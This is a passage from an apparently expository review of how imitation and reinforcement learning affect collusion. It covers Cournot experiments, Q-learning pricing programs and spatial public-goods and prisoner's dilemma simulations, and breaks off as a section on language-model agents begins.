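More firms make collusion harder, probably because a firm gains more by defecting and less by leading the others to cut output. When its rivals collude, a firm that switches to its best response raises its profit by 13% with two firms and by 56% with four. If one of two firms at the Nash outcome cuts its output by 3 units, its profit first falls by 9, then rises to 81 above its starting level once the rival matches the cut. With four firms, the initial loss is again 9, but each rival sees the average output of the other three fall by only 1 unit. If all the rivals match that 1-unit fall,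 the leader ends up only 41 above its starting profit, while each rival gains 93.

### How far the samples carry

A market with 1,200 rounds still provides only one observation of where its firms end up. If 40% of all four-firm markets eventually became collusive, a sample of six would include no collusive markets about 5% of the time. And if three of the 12 Heidelberg markets would have colluded regardless of size, there was a one in 11 chance that all three would be two-firm markets. The contrast between two and four firms is more credible because, as Oechssler and colleagues note, a review of many shorter experiments had also found that four firms are usually enough to prevent collusion. Friedman and colleagues also had only six independent groups for each market size, but median output fell from the first block to the last in all 12 groups.

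The evidence for two firms is stronger. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) observed 18 separate pairs in Berlin for 600 eight-second rounds. They used the same benchmark quantities and profits as Friedman and colleagues. Average output fell from 3.65 in the first 25 rounds to 1.23 in the last 300. Participants again followed only a rival's increases at first, and later followed its cuts too.

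After each round, another 18 pairs also saw a curve of what every other quantity would have earned them against their rival's actual choice. Unlike hypothetical profit, the curve took into account how their own output affected the price. These participants moved quickly towards the Nash quantity and mostly stayed there, averaging 2.62 units in the last 300 rounds. Median earnings over those rounds were 6.01 euros with the curve and 9.56 euros without it. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea suggest that people find best response harder to give up than imitate-the-best because it earns them reasonable profits, while imitate-the-best soon leaves them with very little.

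## Pricing programs that learn only from their own rewards

The participants in these long experiments could see what everyone earned. A pricing program that learns only from its own rewards receives data on its own profit and, in many designs, its rival's prices, but not its rival's profit. It therefore can't copy whoever earns the most. In simulations, such programs usually end up charging more than the Nash price. Economists disagree about whether the programs have learned to punish rivals that undercut them or have merely failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

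### How Q-learning works

Most of these programs use Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action, which here is a price. With a one-round memory, the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous round. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit from charging that price in that state and then always choosing the price with the highest estimate, with later profits counting for less.

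After each round, the program updates a single cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new state)

The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest experience. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses a market in which two firms sell similar goods that cost 1 per unit to make. A firm that raises its price loses only some of its customers. The Nash price is 1.47 and the collusive price is about 1.93. Studies of pricing programs often call the Nash price competitive, although here it is well above cost. The table shows a firm's profit for two possible prices.

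| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Firm charges 1.66 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Suppose both firms have been charging 1.93, with a learning rate α = 0.15 and a discount factor δ = 0.95. One program tries 1.66, for which its current estimate in this state is 5.00. It earns 0.41 and enters a new state, where its highest estimate is 4.60. The updated estimate for 1.66 is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 4.60) = 4.97. The estimate falls even though undercutting raised the firm's profit, because the program expects less profit later from the new state. If the highest estimate there had been 5.20, the estimate for 1.66 would have risen to 5.05.

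The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by picking one at random. A single program in an unchanging environment will eventually learn the best policy if it tries every action in every state often enough. This is not guaranteed when the rival is learning too, because each program keeps changing the environment the other is learning about.

### From quantities to prices

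In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated firms that used Q-learning to choose how much to produce. The firms generally produced less than the Nash quantity but usually did not reach full collusion. Waltman and Kaymak describe Q-learning as one of the few learning models that can explain collusion among firms that cannot punish or communicate with one another.

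Calvano and colleagues doubted that this was collusion in the usual economic sense, which requires firms to protect high prices by threatening to retaliate. Some of Waltman and Kaymak's firms had no memory and gave no weight to future profit, so they could not punish a rival or be deterred by the threat of punishment. Yet these firms cut output even more than the others did. Calvano and colleagues suspected that these firms had simply failed to learn the best strategy.

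In the economists' own simulations, two programs set prices simultaneously, choosing from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each program remembered both prices from the last round, which gave it 15 × 15 = 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. The programs chose at random at first, then did so less and less often. In the version the economists studied most closely, the chance of a random choice was still 67% after 100,000 rounds but only 2% after a million. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted between about 400,000 and several million rounds.

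The economists measured success by the profit gain:

(average profit − Nash profit) / (collusive profit − Nash profit)

The profit gain is 0% at the Nash outcome, where each firm earns 0.22, and 100% under full collusion, where each earns 0.34. A gain of 85% therefore means a profit of about 0.32 per firm. Average gains ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. In the version studied most closely, both programs charged the same constant price in only 28% of sessions, and prices kept cycling in 36%.

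Klein (2021) had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, so that each could respond to the other's current price. Prices again ended up above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that Klein's programs learned Edgeworth cycles, in which firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply and the cycle restarts. Firms that take turns under win-continue, lose-reverse reach the Nash outcome instead, but that rule doesn't use the rival's price.

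### The case for punishment

Calvano and colleagues argued that their programs had learned to punish undercutting. When they forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round, the rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The undercutting program usually lost more during this price war than it had gained from undercutting.

Calvano and colleagues also changed how much the programs valued future profit. Punishment can deter only a firm that values future profit, and when they reduced the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Most of the remaining 16% could be due to rounding, since charging the first available price above the Nash price gives a gain of about 12%. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. The researchers concluded that the programs set high prices because they had learned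 sophisticated strategies, not because they were unable to learn competitive ones.

This evidence has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. The discount factor also appears in the update formula, so changing it alters how the program learns as well as how much weight it gives to future punishment. They suggest this is why the profit gain rose slightly again at even lower discount factors.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

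In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested the punishment explanation in much more detail. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market for two million rounds each, then switched off learning and exploration so that each program followed a fixed table.

The study used a collusion index based on prices instead of profits, with 0 for the Nash price and 1 for the collusive price. The index averaged 0.669, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. If both firms charged that price, their profit gain would be about 86%, so the programs were about as successful as those of Calvano and colleagues.

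| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to cut its price for a round | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and both returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 |
| Force one program to raise its price to the collusive level for a round | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, and prices then recovered in the same way |
| Match a program with an opponent that cooperates until undercut, then charges the Nash price forever | 1,577 of 2,048 programs undercut it within four rounds |
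| Calculate the most profitable plan against the partner's fixed table | It raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average |

The first test reproduces the earlier finding, but the second suggests a different explanation for it. A firm that wanted to protect high prices would have little reason to start a price war when its rival charged more. Epivent and Lambin had already reported price wars after a price increase in the same market. These price wars do not by themselves rule out punishment, because a strategy can in principle punish any departure from the agreed price, including an increase.

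Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore traced where prices go from every possible starting point. With fixed tables, the last two prices determine the next two. Only 225 price pairs are possible, so the programs must eventually repeat one and then cycle. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same final price pair or cycle, so prices would end up there after any undercut, whatever the programs' reasons for changing them.

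For comparison, the economists gave some pairs of programs tables filled with random numbers. These pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, taking about 14 rounds to do so. Trained pairs returned more reliably, in 99% of trials, and faster, in about five rounds. But a return alone is weak evidence of punishment, because the pairs with random tables usually returned too.

The tables were able to represent a punishment strategy. The economists wrote two by hand, one that punished a rival for as long as it undercut and one that never stopped once it started punishing, and both worked as intended. The learned tables showed no such pattern. Their responses to different rival prices were only weakly related to the best responses, with an average rank correlation of 0.18.

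Calculating the best plan tests deterrence more directly. Undercutting for one round did not pay in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But in that test, the program immediately went back to its old table and joined the price war. A program that knew how its partner would respond could earn more by planning all its later prices around those responses. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response to their partner.

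Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, both programs played best responses in the states they reached. In the audit, only one pair did. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to which deviations were checked. As they read it, Calvano and colleagues checked whether a program could gain by changing one price and then following its table again, while the audit allowed any sequence of prices.

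The audit also included five pairs trained with the original stopping rule. The best plan still raised profit by 10.4%, so shorter training explains at most part of the gap. Because the audit covered only one type of program, in one market and with one discount factor, it does not explain why Calvano and colleagues found lower prices when programs gave less weight to future profits. The rivals' responses did make a simple undercut unprofitable, even though the programs apparently had no general strategy for punishing undercutting.

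### New partners

The economists then paired programs from separate training runs. Across 2,000 random matchings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a drop in the average price from about 1.78 to 1.53. Programs did no better with new partners when their original pairs had settled on the same price. Each program's table had developed alongside one particular partner's, and a shared history of the same high price was not enough for it to coordinate with a different partner.

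Calvano and colleagues had earlier tried something similar but let the programs continue learning. The programs' profit gain first fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. The low point is close to the audit's result, since two firms both charging the audit's average price of 1.53 would have a profit gain of about 22%. A new rival can therefore disrupt high prices, but perhaps only temporarily.

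Eschenbaum and colleagues found the same collapse in a version with 20 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report no collapse when each program observed only its own last price. Such programs have less information about their partners, so they have less opportunity to adapt to one partner's pricing patterns.

### Undercutting that nobody tries

Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that the programs appear to collude on high prices because they haven't explored enough to learn what else would be profitable, not because they are sophisticated. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved that poor exploration can lead to high prices even with a very simple starting table.

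Suppose every cell starts at zero and both programs happen to charge 1.93 in every round of the exploration phase. After both have charged 1.93 once, the next profit of 0.34 raises the estimate for repeating that price to 0.15 × 0.34 = 0.05. The estimates for all other prices remain zero, so both programs keep charging 1.93 when exploration ends. Neither learns that it could have earned 0.41 by charging 1.66 while the other charged 1.93.

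Any other profitable price, including the Nash price, could become permanent in the same way. Chica and colleagues calculate a minimum probability for this outcome from just one lucky sequence of choices. The proof therefore shows that high prices can persist without punishment, but not how often they do.

The programs of Calvano and colleagues explored much more. Random choices alone led them to try each cell about 20 times on average. But most of these trials came early, when the rival was also choosing largely at random, so the program learned little from them about undercutting the rival it would eventually face. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that as exploration fades, the programs visit fewer and fewer states and stop correcting the rest of their tables.

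Programs can also draw the wrong conclusion from prices they have tried. Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) found that two programs that learn together can make similar errors at the same time, which keeps their prices high. In the table of profits above, a program earns more by charging 1.66 than 1.93, whichever of the two prices its rival charges. But suppose it tries 1.66 only when its rival does too. It then earns 0.29, compared with 0.34 when both charge 1.93, so 1.93 looks better. Firms using win-continue, lose-reverse make the same mistake when they move together.

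Taywade and colleagues studied quantity-setting programs that had no memory of past rounds and could not observe their rivals. The programs still partly colluded in small markets. Those that gradually eliminated less profitable quantities colluded more than those that kept exploring all of them, which fits the explanation based on exploration. But changing how often the programs explored made little difference to the final outcome, so the amount of exploration can't fully explain the collusion.

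In the audited market, programs colluded less when they had more prices to choose from. With the same amount of training, the collusion index was 0.64 with 15 prices, 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. With more prices, the programs have far more states to explore and get less experience of each. Limited experience therefore does not always lead to more collusion, although prices stayed above the Nash level.

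### Faster learners

A million rounds would take 114 years if firms changed their prices once an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied whether more modern programs could learn to collude sooner. He used soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices. When the program tries one price, it also updates its estimates for similar prices. It can explore more in states where it is less certain what to do.

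In 100 simulations of the same market, prices first fell towards the Nash level and then rose. After 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years at one round an hour, the average profit gain was about 30%, with a range from 10% to 60%. These programs learned much faster than Q-learning but made smaller gains. Some profit gain is possible without any strategy, because almost all allowed prices are above the Nash price.

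When Frick forced programs to undercut their rivals for one round, the undercut was unprofitable in 36% of cases. In the others, it usually raised discounted profit by much less than 1%. He interprets the unprofitable cases as learned punishment. But undercutting was unprofitable in 41% of cases after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash level. A firm can't gain by changing its price at the Nash level, so an unprofitable undercut doesn't by itself prove that a program has learned to punish. Frick's test also covers only the one-round undercut, which was unprofitable in most of the audited pairs even though better plans were available.

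Another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months if prices are set hourly. Frick found that these programs kept their prices high whatever their rivals did. A rival could easily exploit them, but buyers would pay high prices as long as no rival did so.

### What the theory allows

Repeated games usually have many equilibria, because players can respond to what others did earlier. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) proved that Q-learning can settle close to a very wide range of them, provided each firm earns more than it could secure if its rivals did their best to hold its profit down. This range includes full collusion, repeated play of the Nash outcome, and often outcomes that are worse for the firms than Nash.

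The firms must care enough about the future and remember enough past rounds, and their tables must start close to the ones that support the outcome. The theorem therefore shows which outcomes can last once the programs are near them, but it doesn't predict which outcome the programs will reach from an arbitrary start.

Wang and Wu predict which outcomes will prevail among firms that test and respond to beliefs about their rivals. Unlike Q-learning programs, these firms need to know how their actions affect their profits. They also have to coordinate periods when they all keep their strategies fixed while they gather evidence.

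Wang and Wu prove that every long-run outcome gives even the lowest-earning firm more than its Nash profit. Their proof relies on a punishment strategy the firms can follow, in which they cooperate until they detect a departure, then produce their Nash quantities for a fixed number of rounds. The punishment must last long enough to cost a firm more than it gains by cheating. In the two-firm Cournot market with a price of 100 minus total output, a firm gains 153 by cheating on the collusive outcome for one round. Each round at the Nash outcome costs it 136 compared with collusion, so two rounds of punishment are enough if it values future profits almost as much as current ones.

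Firms with identical costs can earn profits arbitrarily close to those of full collusion if they are patient enough, have enough memory, observe accurately and use suitable learning settings. Longer memory never leaves the lowest-earning firm worse off, apart from a small error due to inaccurate beliefs. These firms can understand and carry out punishments, which the audited Q-learning programs apparently could not.

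### What makes these programs compete

If programs charge high prices because they lack information about what other prices would earn, supplying it should bring prices down. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, compared ordinary Q-learning with what they call synchronous updating. An ordinary program updates its estimate only for the price it charged. Under synchronous updating, it also calculates what every other price would have earned in the same round and updates those estimates too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that this drove prices down to the competitive level when the programs were designed to maximize only current profit.

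Suppose both firms in the example charge 1.93. An ordinary program learns only that 1.93 earned 0.34, while one with synchronous updating also learns that 1.66 would have earned 0.41. The synchronous program therefore switches to 1.66. The best response to 1.66 is about 1.55, and the best response to that is about 1.51, so the two firms approach the Nash price of 1.47.

This calculation includes the effect of the firm's own choice on the market, which the hypothetical profit used in some genetic-algorithm simulations leaves out. It therefore leads to the Nash price rather than a price equal to cost. People in the Berlin experiment who saw what every other quantity would have earned also moved towards the Nash outcome.

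A program needs a model of demand to make this calculation, so it no longer learns only from its own rewards. The result covers programs that ignore the future. A patient program would still have to learn how its rival would respond in later rounds, which the current round's counterfactual profits do not show.

Competition between the programs' designers can also lower prices. Carissimo and colleagues simulated two designers who each chose a Q-learning program's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. Each designer had 1,000 possible combinations, and the simulations ran all one million pairings for 40,000 rounds. Only one pairing left neither designer able to earn more by changing their own settings, and its prices were only slightly above the competitive level. The most collusive pairings required the designers to coordinate on different settings for their two programs.

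This result partly reflects how Carissimo and colleagues measured profit. They counted everything the programs earned while learning, so exploration lowered the total, whereas Calvano and colleagues counted only profits after the programs settled. Carissimo and colleagues also used a much simpler market, with seven possible prices and all buyers choosing the cheaper seller. The results still suggest that it matters whether each firm chooses its own settings or one supplier chooses them for everyone.

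### Adding imitation

Few studies add imitation to reinforcement learning in the same market. The most direct comparison is a Cournot study by Xu (2020), which Taywade and colleagues describe. Xu used the same markets as Waltman and Kaymak, but let firms choose any quantity instead of one from a list, and replaced the table with a function.

Firms that learned only from their own rewards reached the Nash outcome. When they could also copy their most profitable competitor, they could end up anywhere between the Nash and competitive outcomes. Longer memory moved them closer to Nash. Alós-Ferrer found the same range for firms that only imitate but remember past profits.

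Xu's comparison supports the view that imitation makes reinforcement learners more competitive. But it started with firms that had reached the Nash outcome, so it doesn't show whether imitation would break up collusion. Waltman and Kaymak's firms and those of Taywade and colleagues partly colluded in the same markets, which suggests that the method of reinforcement learning matters even without imitation. The price-setting studies by Calvano and colleagues and by Frick don't show whether imitation would break up collusion either, because their programs could not see what their rivals earned.

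## Social dilemmas: copying neighbours compared with Q-learning

Direct comparisons between copying and reinforcement learning are more common in research on cooperation than in research on markets. Copying leads to more cooperation than learning from own experience in some of these comparisons and to less in others. The result depends largely on whether players copy the same people they play against, and on who plays with whom.

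### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, use these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −0.5 |
| Player defects | 1.5 | 0 |

A player earns 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the Nash equilibrium, although both players would earn more if both cooperated.

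The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. In the version used here, five players each contribute one unit or nothing. The pot is multiplied by a return factor, r, instead of always being doubled, and is then split equally among all five, so each unit returns r/5 to the player who contributed it. If r is between 1 and 5, every contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. For example, if r is 3 and three players contribute, the pot grows to 9 and each player receives 1.8, which leaves the contributors with a net gain of 0.8 and the other two with 1.8.

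### Copying when everyone plays everyone

Many models of cooperation use a looser rule than imitate-the-best. Under the Fermi rule, a player picks a neighbour at random and copies its action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(neighbour's payoff − own payoff) / K)).

The constant K sets how much chance affects copying. If K is 0.1, the probability that a player copies a neighbour is 50% if both earned the same amount, 73% if the neighbour earned 0.1 more, and 27% if the neighbour earned 0.1 less.

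Suppose 100 players all play the prisoner's dilemma with one another, and 60 of them cooperate. Each cooperator earns 59 from the other cooperators and loses 20 to the defectors, for a total of 39. Each defector earns 90. Players who compare payoffs will mostly switch to defection until everyone defects and earns nothing, whereas each would have earned 99 if all had cooperated.

A player who only compared its own payoffs from round to round could also learn to defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff against any given set of opponents. In the Cournot market, copying pushes firms past the Nash outcome to one that is worse for them. This can't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone already defects at the Nash outcome and players can't do more than defect.

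Imitation and learning from own experience favour different actions in the public goods game once r exceeds 5. If r is 6 and all five players contribute, each earns 5. If one stops contributing, it earns 4.8 and the others earn 3.8. Judged by its own experience, the player made a mistake, but it now earns more than the others, so they copy it. This is the spite effect again, and it can end with nobody contributing even though each contribution would have returned more to the contributor than it put in.

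*Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) confirms that cooperation dies out under copying when each player's group is the whole population. If players form small groups at random in every round, cooperators do better than defectors only when r exceeds the group size, which is also when contributing raises a player's own payoff. Players may then copy members of other groups, so a player who harms its own group is no longer sure to look successful by comparison. Firms that copy their counterparts in other markets reach the Nash outcome for the same reason.

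### Clusters on a grid

Cooperators can survive when players copy their neighbours, provided those neighbours are fixed. Suppose each player on a large grid plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Cooperators fill one half of the grid and defectors fill the other. A cooperator on the boundary has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it earns 2.5. The defector next to it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.5. If these two compare payoffs, the defector will probably start cooperating.

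Payoffs depend on how cooperators and defectors are clustered. A single cooperator among defectors earns −2 while each of its neighbours earns 1.5, so it soon switches to defection. A single defector among cooperators earns 6 while each of its neighbours earns 2.5, so defection at first spreads from it. As defection spreads, defectors have more defecting neighbours and their payoffs fall.

Firms in a Cournot market have no such protection. They all sell at one price, so firms that limit their output can't protect one another from firms that produce more.

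### Two thresholds for cooperation

In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the Fermi rule with Q-learning on a 100-by-100 grid of players. Each player's group consisted of the player and its four nearest neighbours. The researchers raised the return factor until cooperation appeared.

| | Copying (Fermi rule, K = 0.1) | Q-learning |
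|---|---|---|
| What a player uses | Its own payoff and a neighbour's action and payoff | Its own payoff, and whether more, fewer or exactly half of its neighbours cooperate |
| What it remembers | Nothing beyond the last round | Six estimates: one for each action in each of the three situations |
| Cooperation appears at | r ≈ 4.59 | r ≈ 3.29 |
| Cooperators just above the threshold | Gathered in shifting clusters | Scattered across the grid |

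Q-learners therefore began to cooperate at a much lower return and without needing clusters, although defecting still gave a higher payoff in any single round. The copying threshold was slightly higher, about 4.80, when all players updated at the same time, as the Q-learners did.

Zheng and colleagues explain the difference by looking at players whose neighbours mostly defect. At r = 3.32, a player with four defecting neighbours loses 0.34 by contributing and earns nothing by defecting. If one neighbour cooperates, the player earns 0.33 by contributing and 0.66 by defecting. The Q-learner can't tell these situations apart, because both count as "fewer than half". But it learns that universal defection earns nothing and that a more cooperative neighbourhood would earn it more later. Its estimates for the two actions stay close together, so it usually defects but sometimes rates cooperation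 higher.

In these simulations, cooperators eventually earned more on average than defectors. A player with a given set of neighbours always earns more by defecting, so cooperators must have had more cooperating neighbours on average. Pricing programs that change their prices together can similarly overestimate the value of a high price.

Cooperation failed when the Q-learners gave little weight to future payoffs or quickly overwrote old experience. Letting players leave the game for a fixed payoff of 1 lowered the return r needed for cooperation to about 2.02. But between about 2.13 and 2.50, raising r reduced cooperation, apparently because players wavered between defecting and opting out, which made their neighbours' future payoffs less predictable.

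### How much the thresholds depend on the model

The gap between 4.59 and 3.29 is not a general measure of the difference between copying and Q-learning, because the Q-learners in this study also chose at random 1% of the time. They could therefore rediscover cooperation after everyone had defected, whereas players using the Fermi rule can't copy an action that nobody around them uses.

The outcome also depends on which payoffs players count. Each player on the grid belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. Each Q-learner counted only the payoff from the group centred on itself. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), copiers who add up their payoffs from all five groups can sustain some cooperation above r = 3.74, but cooperators eliminate defectors only above r = 5.49.

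Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPPO-LCR*, counted all five payoffs for every kind of learner and found a different ranking. At r = 4.4, 76% of copiers cooperated, compared with just under half of Q-learners. All the copiers cooperated once r reached 5.1, while cooperation among Q-learners never exceeded 60%, even at r = 6. The starting layout helped the copiers, because cooperators began as one large cluster filling half the grid.

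Yang and colleagues also tested proximal policy optimisation, the method that kept prices high in some pricing simulations. In the public goods game, these learners all defected below r = 5 and switched to cooperation near that point, where a player's own share of the return begins to exceed the amount contributed. So at r = 4.4, two methods that learn from an agent's own payoffs gave very different results. The choice of reinforcement learning method can matter as much as the choice between reinforcement learning and copying.

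Copying neighbours and Q-learning may lead to similar outcomes in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) studied Q-learners on grids with empty spaces, where players could move. They found evidence that fixed update rules and learned ones can produce qualitatively equivalent results.

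### When the network matters

Cimini and Sánchez tested several learning rules on three kinds of network, most of them with 1,000 players: a regular grid, a network with a few highly connected hubs, and a network that changed at random after every round. Players who had just cooperated did so again with a probability that depended on how many neighbours had cooperated, while players who had just defected cooperated next with a probability that didn't depend on their neighbours' choices. After each round, players adjusted these probabilities, either by copying another player's or by learning from their own payoffs.

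When players copied their neighbours, how much they cooperated depended heavily on the network, and often everyone ended up defecting, especially when the network kept changing. Imitate-the-best sustained cooperation on grids and around hubs. Players who moved towards their best response always ended up defecting.

The reinforcement learners cooperated about 30% of the time on every network. They compared their average payoff per neighbour with an aspiration level of 0.5, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A payoff above that level made them more likely to repeat their action, and a payoff below it made them less likely to.

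Suppose such a player has defected twice in a row and has a 40% chance of cooperating next. If all its neighbours also defected, it earned nothing, which falls short of its aspiration, so its chance of cooperating rises to 43%. If they all cooperated, it earned 1.5 per neighbour, which meets its aspiration, so its chance of cooperating falls to 36%. Defecting therefore satisfies players only when few others defect, which keeps cooperation from dying out or taking over.

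These learners never looked at their neighbours' payoffs, so a successful cluster could not spread by being copied. But the result depended on the payoff they aspired to. When they aspired to less than the payoff for mutual defection, they were content to defect, and cooperation could survive only on fixed networks. About 50% cooperated when they aspired to more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

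Connections can also matter to reinforcement learners that observe their neighbours' actions. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave each player on a grid between one and 12 neighbours. The players used Q-learning and could see how many of their neighbours had cooperated. They played a milder prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gained them only 0.1.

Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours. With one neighbour, players almost always defected except when exploring at random. With three, they cooperated for about six rounds at a time and defected for about 15. With 12, they typically returned to defection after a single round of cooperation. Their tables then covered 13 situations, many of which the players rarely met, so they never settled on a stable policy. When players gave future payoffs a weight of 0.7 or less, cooperation was negligible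 for any number of neighbours.

Ku and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of information is best for cooperation. However, they varied the amount of information by changing the number of neighbours, which also changed how many opponents each player had. A player with 12 opponents has less influence over each one's experience than a player with three. Separating the two effects would require keeping the number of opponents fixed and varying only how many of them a player can see.

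On networks with hubs, Q-learners with four neighbours cooperated most, and hubs almost always defected. Under copying, hubs usually cooperate and help to sustain cooperation around them. With the payoffs in the table above, a defecting hub with 20 cooperating neighbours earns 30 at first, but its payoff falls towards zero as the neighbours copy it, whereas a cooperating hub becomes more successful as others copy it. Q-learners do not copy the hub, so its choice does not spread in this way. The scoring may also contribute to the contrast, because Ku and colleagues averaged payoffs over neighbours, which kept hubs from earning more simply by playing more games.

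### What people do

It is not clear which kind of model describes people better. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite an experiment in which imitation could account for about 62% of choices. Cimini and Sánchez cite a reanalysis of the same experiment that fits a different pattern, in which people responded to their neighbours' cooperation if they had just cooperated themselves and largely ignored it if they had just defected. In two large experiments, the network had no effect on how much people cooperated. Cimini and Sánchez's reinforcement learning model predicts this result, but most of their copying models do not.

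In experiments where people contribute to a group, contributions often start high and then fall. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated information about people's own payoffs from information about what others in their group had done. Their results favour the explanation that people gradually learn which choices earn them more, over the explanation many researchers have given, that disappointed cooperators retaliate against others. In people, learning from own experience may therefore reduce cooperation.

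People may also use both kinds of learning. In their review, Zheng and colleagues report that simulated populations that combine rules, such as Q-learning and the Fermi rule, often cooperate more than populations that use only one. They also caution that few behavioural experiments have tested reinforcement learning directly, and that other learning models may reproduce the same behaviour.

### Copying successful groups

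All the copiers so far compared individuals' payoffs. In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied players who belong to several groups and can also compare the groups' average payoffs. Suppose r is 3 and a player belongs to two groups of five. In one group, four members contribute 1 unit each and earn 1.4 each, while the fifth contributes nothing and earns 2.4, so the average is 1.6. In the other, only one member contributes and loses 0.4, while the other four earn 0.6 each, so the average is 0.4.

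If the player copies the most successful individual, it copies the defector who earned 2.4. If it picks the more successful group and copies a random member, it has an 80% chance of copying a cooperator. Within a group, defectors always earn more than cooperators, but groups with more cooperators earn more on average when r is above 1.

In the model, players choose in proportion to success instead of always picking the best, and they occasionally switch behaviour at random. Wang and colleagues calculated how large r must be relative to the group size for cooperators to outnumber defectors in the long run. In their approximate formulas for large populations, k is the number of groups each player belongs to and g is the size of each group.

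| Whom players tend to copy | Threshold for r/g | r needed if k = 2 and g = 5 | Average threshold for r/g in five real political networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful individuals | 1 | 5 | 1.207 |
| Successful members of successful groups | (kg + k)/(kg + k + g − 1) | 3.75 | 0.846 |
| Random members of successful groups | k/(k + g − 1) | 1.67 | 0.103 |

These thresholds mark the point where cooperators become the majority, so they are not directly comparable with the grid study's 4.59 and 3.29. The theory also assumes that payoffs only weakly influence whom players copy.

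When players copy successful individuals in a smaller population of N players, the threshold is (N − 1)/(N − g). With 20 players in groups of five it is 1.27, so r must exceed 6.3, although a player gains from contributing once r exceeds 5. As the population shrinks towards a single group, the threshold grows without limit, because players compare themselves only with their direct opponents. With only one group, copying successful groups doesn't help either, because there is no other group to compare and players who use that rule copy at random.

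When players could also copy one another's learning rules, cooperators were consistently more likely than defectors to copy successful groups, though the difference was often small. In a network of historians who had written papers together, 15.1% of players both cooperated and copied successful groups, compared with about 12.8% who cooperated and used each of the other two learning rules.

Whom players copy matters even if they compare only individuals. Jost and Li (2013), in *Group level effects of social versus individual learning*, simulated buyers and sellers who met in random pairs to bargain over 50 units. When some of the sellers could copy successful sellers nearby while all the buyers learned individually, the price settled at 27 instead of the even split of 25, so the sellers gained at the buyers' expense. The sellers copied other sellers, with whom they did not bargain, so copying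 spread good bargaining positions instead of rewarding sellers for harming one another.

The same could happen if firms copied members of successful markets. Suppose two firms in one Cournot market each produce the collusive quantity of 24.75 and earn 1,225. In another market, one firm produces 24.75 and earns 919, while its rival produces 37.125 and earns 1,378. A firm in a third market would choose 37.125 if it copied the most profitable firm, but 24.75 if it copied a firm from the market with the higher average profit. Choosing 24.75 would bring its own market closer to collusion and raise the price its customers pay.

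## Language-model agents: private histories and copying the successful

Q-learning programs and simulated imitators follow rules that their designers wrote. An agent built on a large language model has no explicit rule for choosing a price or deciding whether to cooperate. The model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the agent uses it to read a prompt describing the situation and write a reply. In the studies below, the model stays the same during a run, so an agent's behaviour can adapt only if its prompt changes.

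Researchers can let an agent learn from its own record by adding each round's results to its prompt, which is called in-context learning. They can also replace the instructions of unsuccessful agents with those of successful ones, which is copying by payoff. In both cases, the model already has some information about pricing and cooperation from its training, and researchers can easily mistake the effects of that information for new learning.

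### Sellers that read their own history

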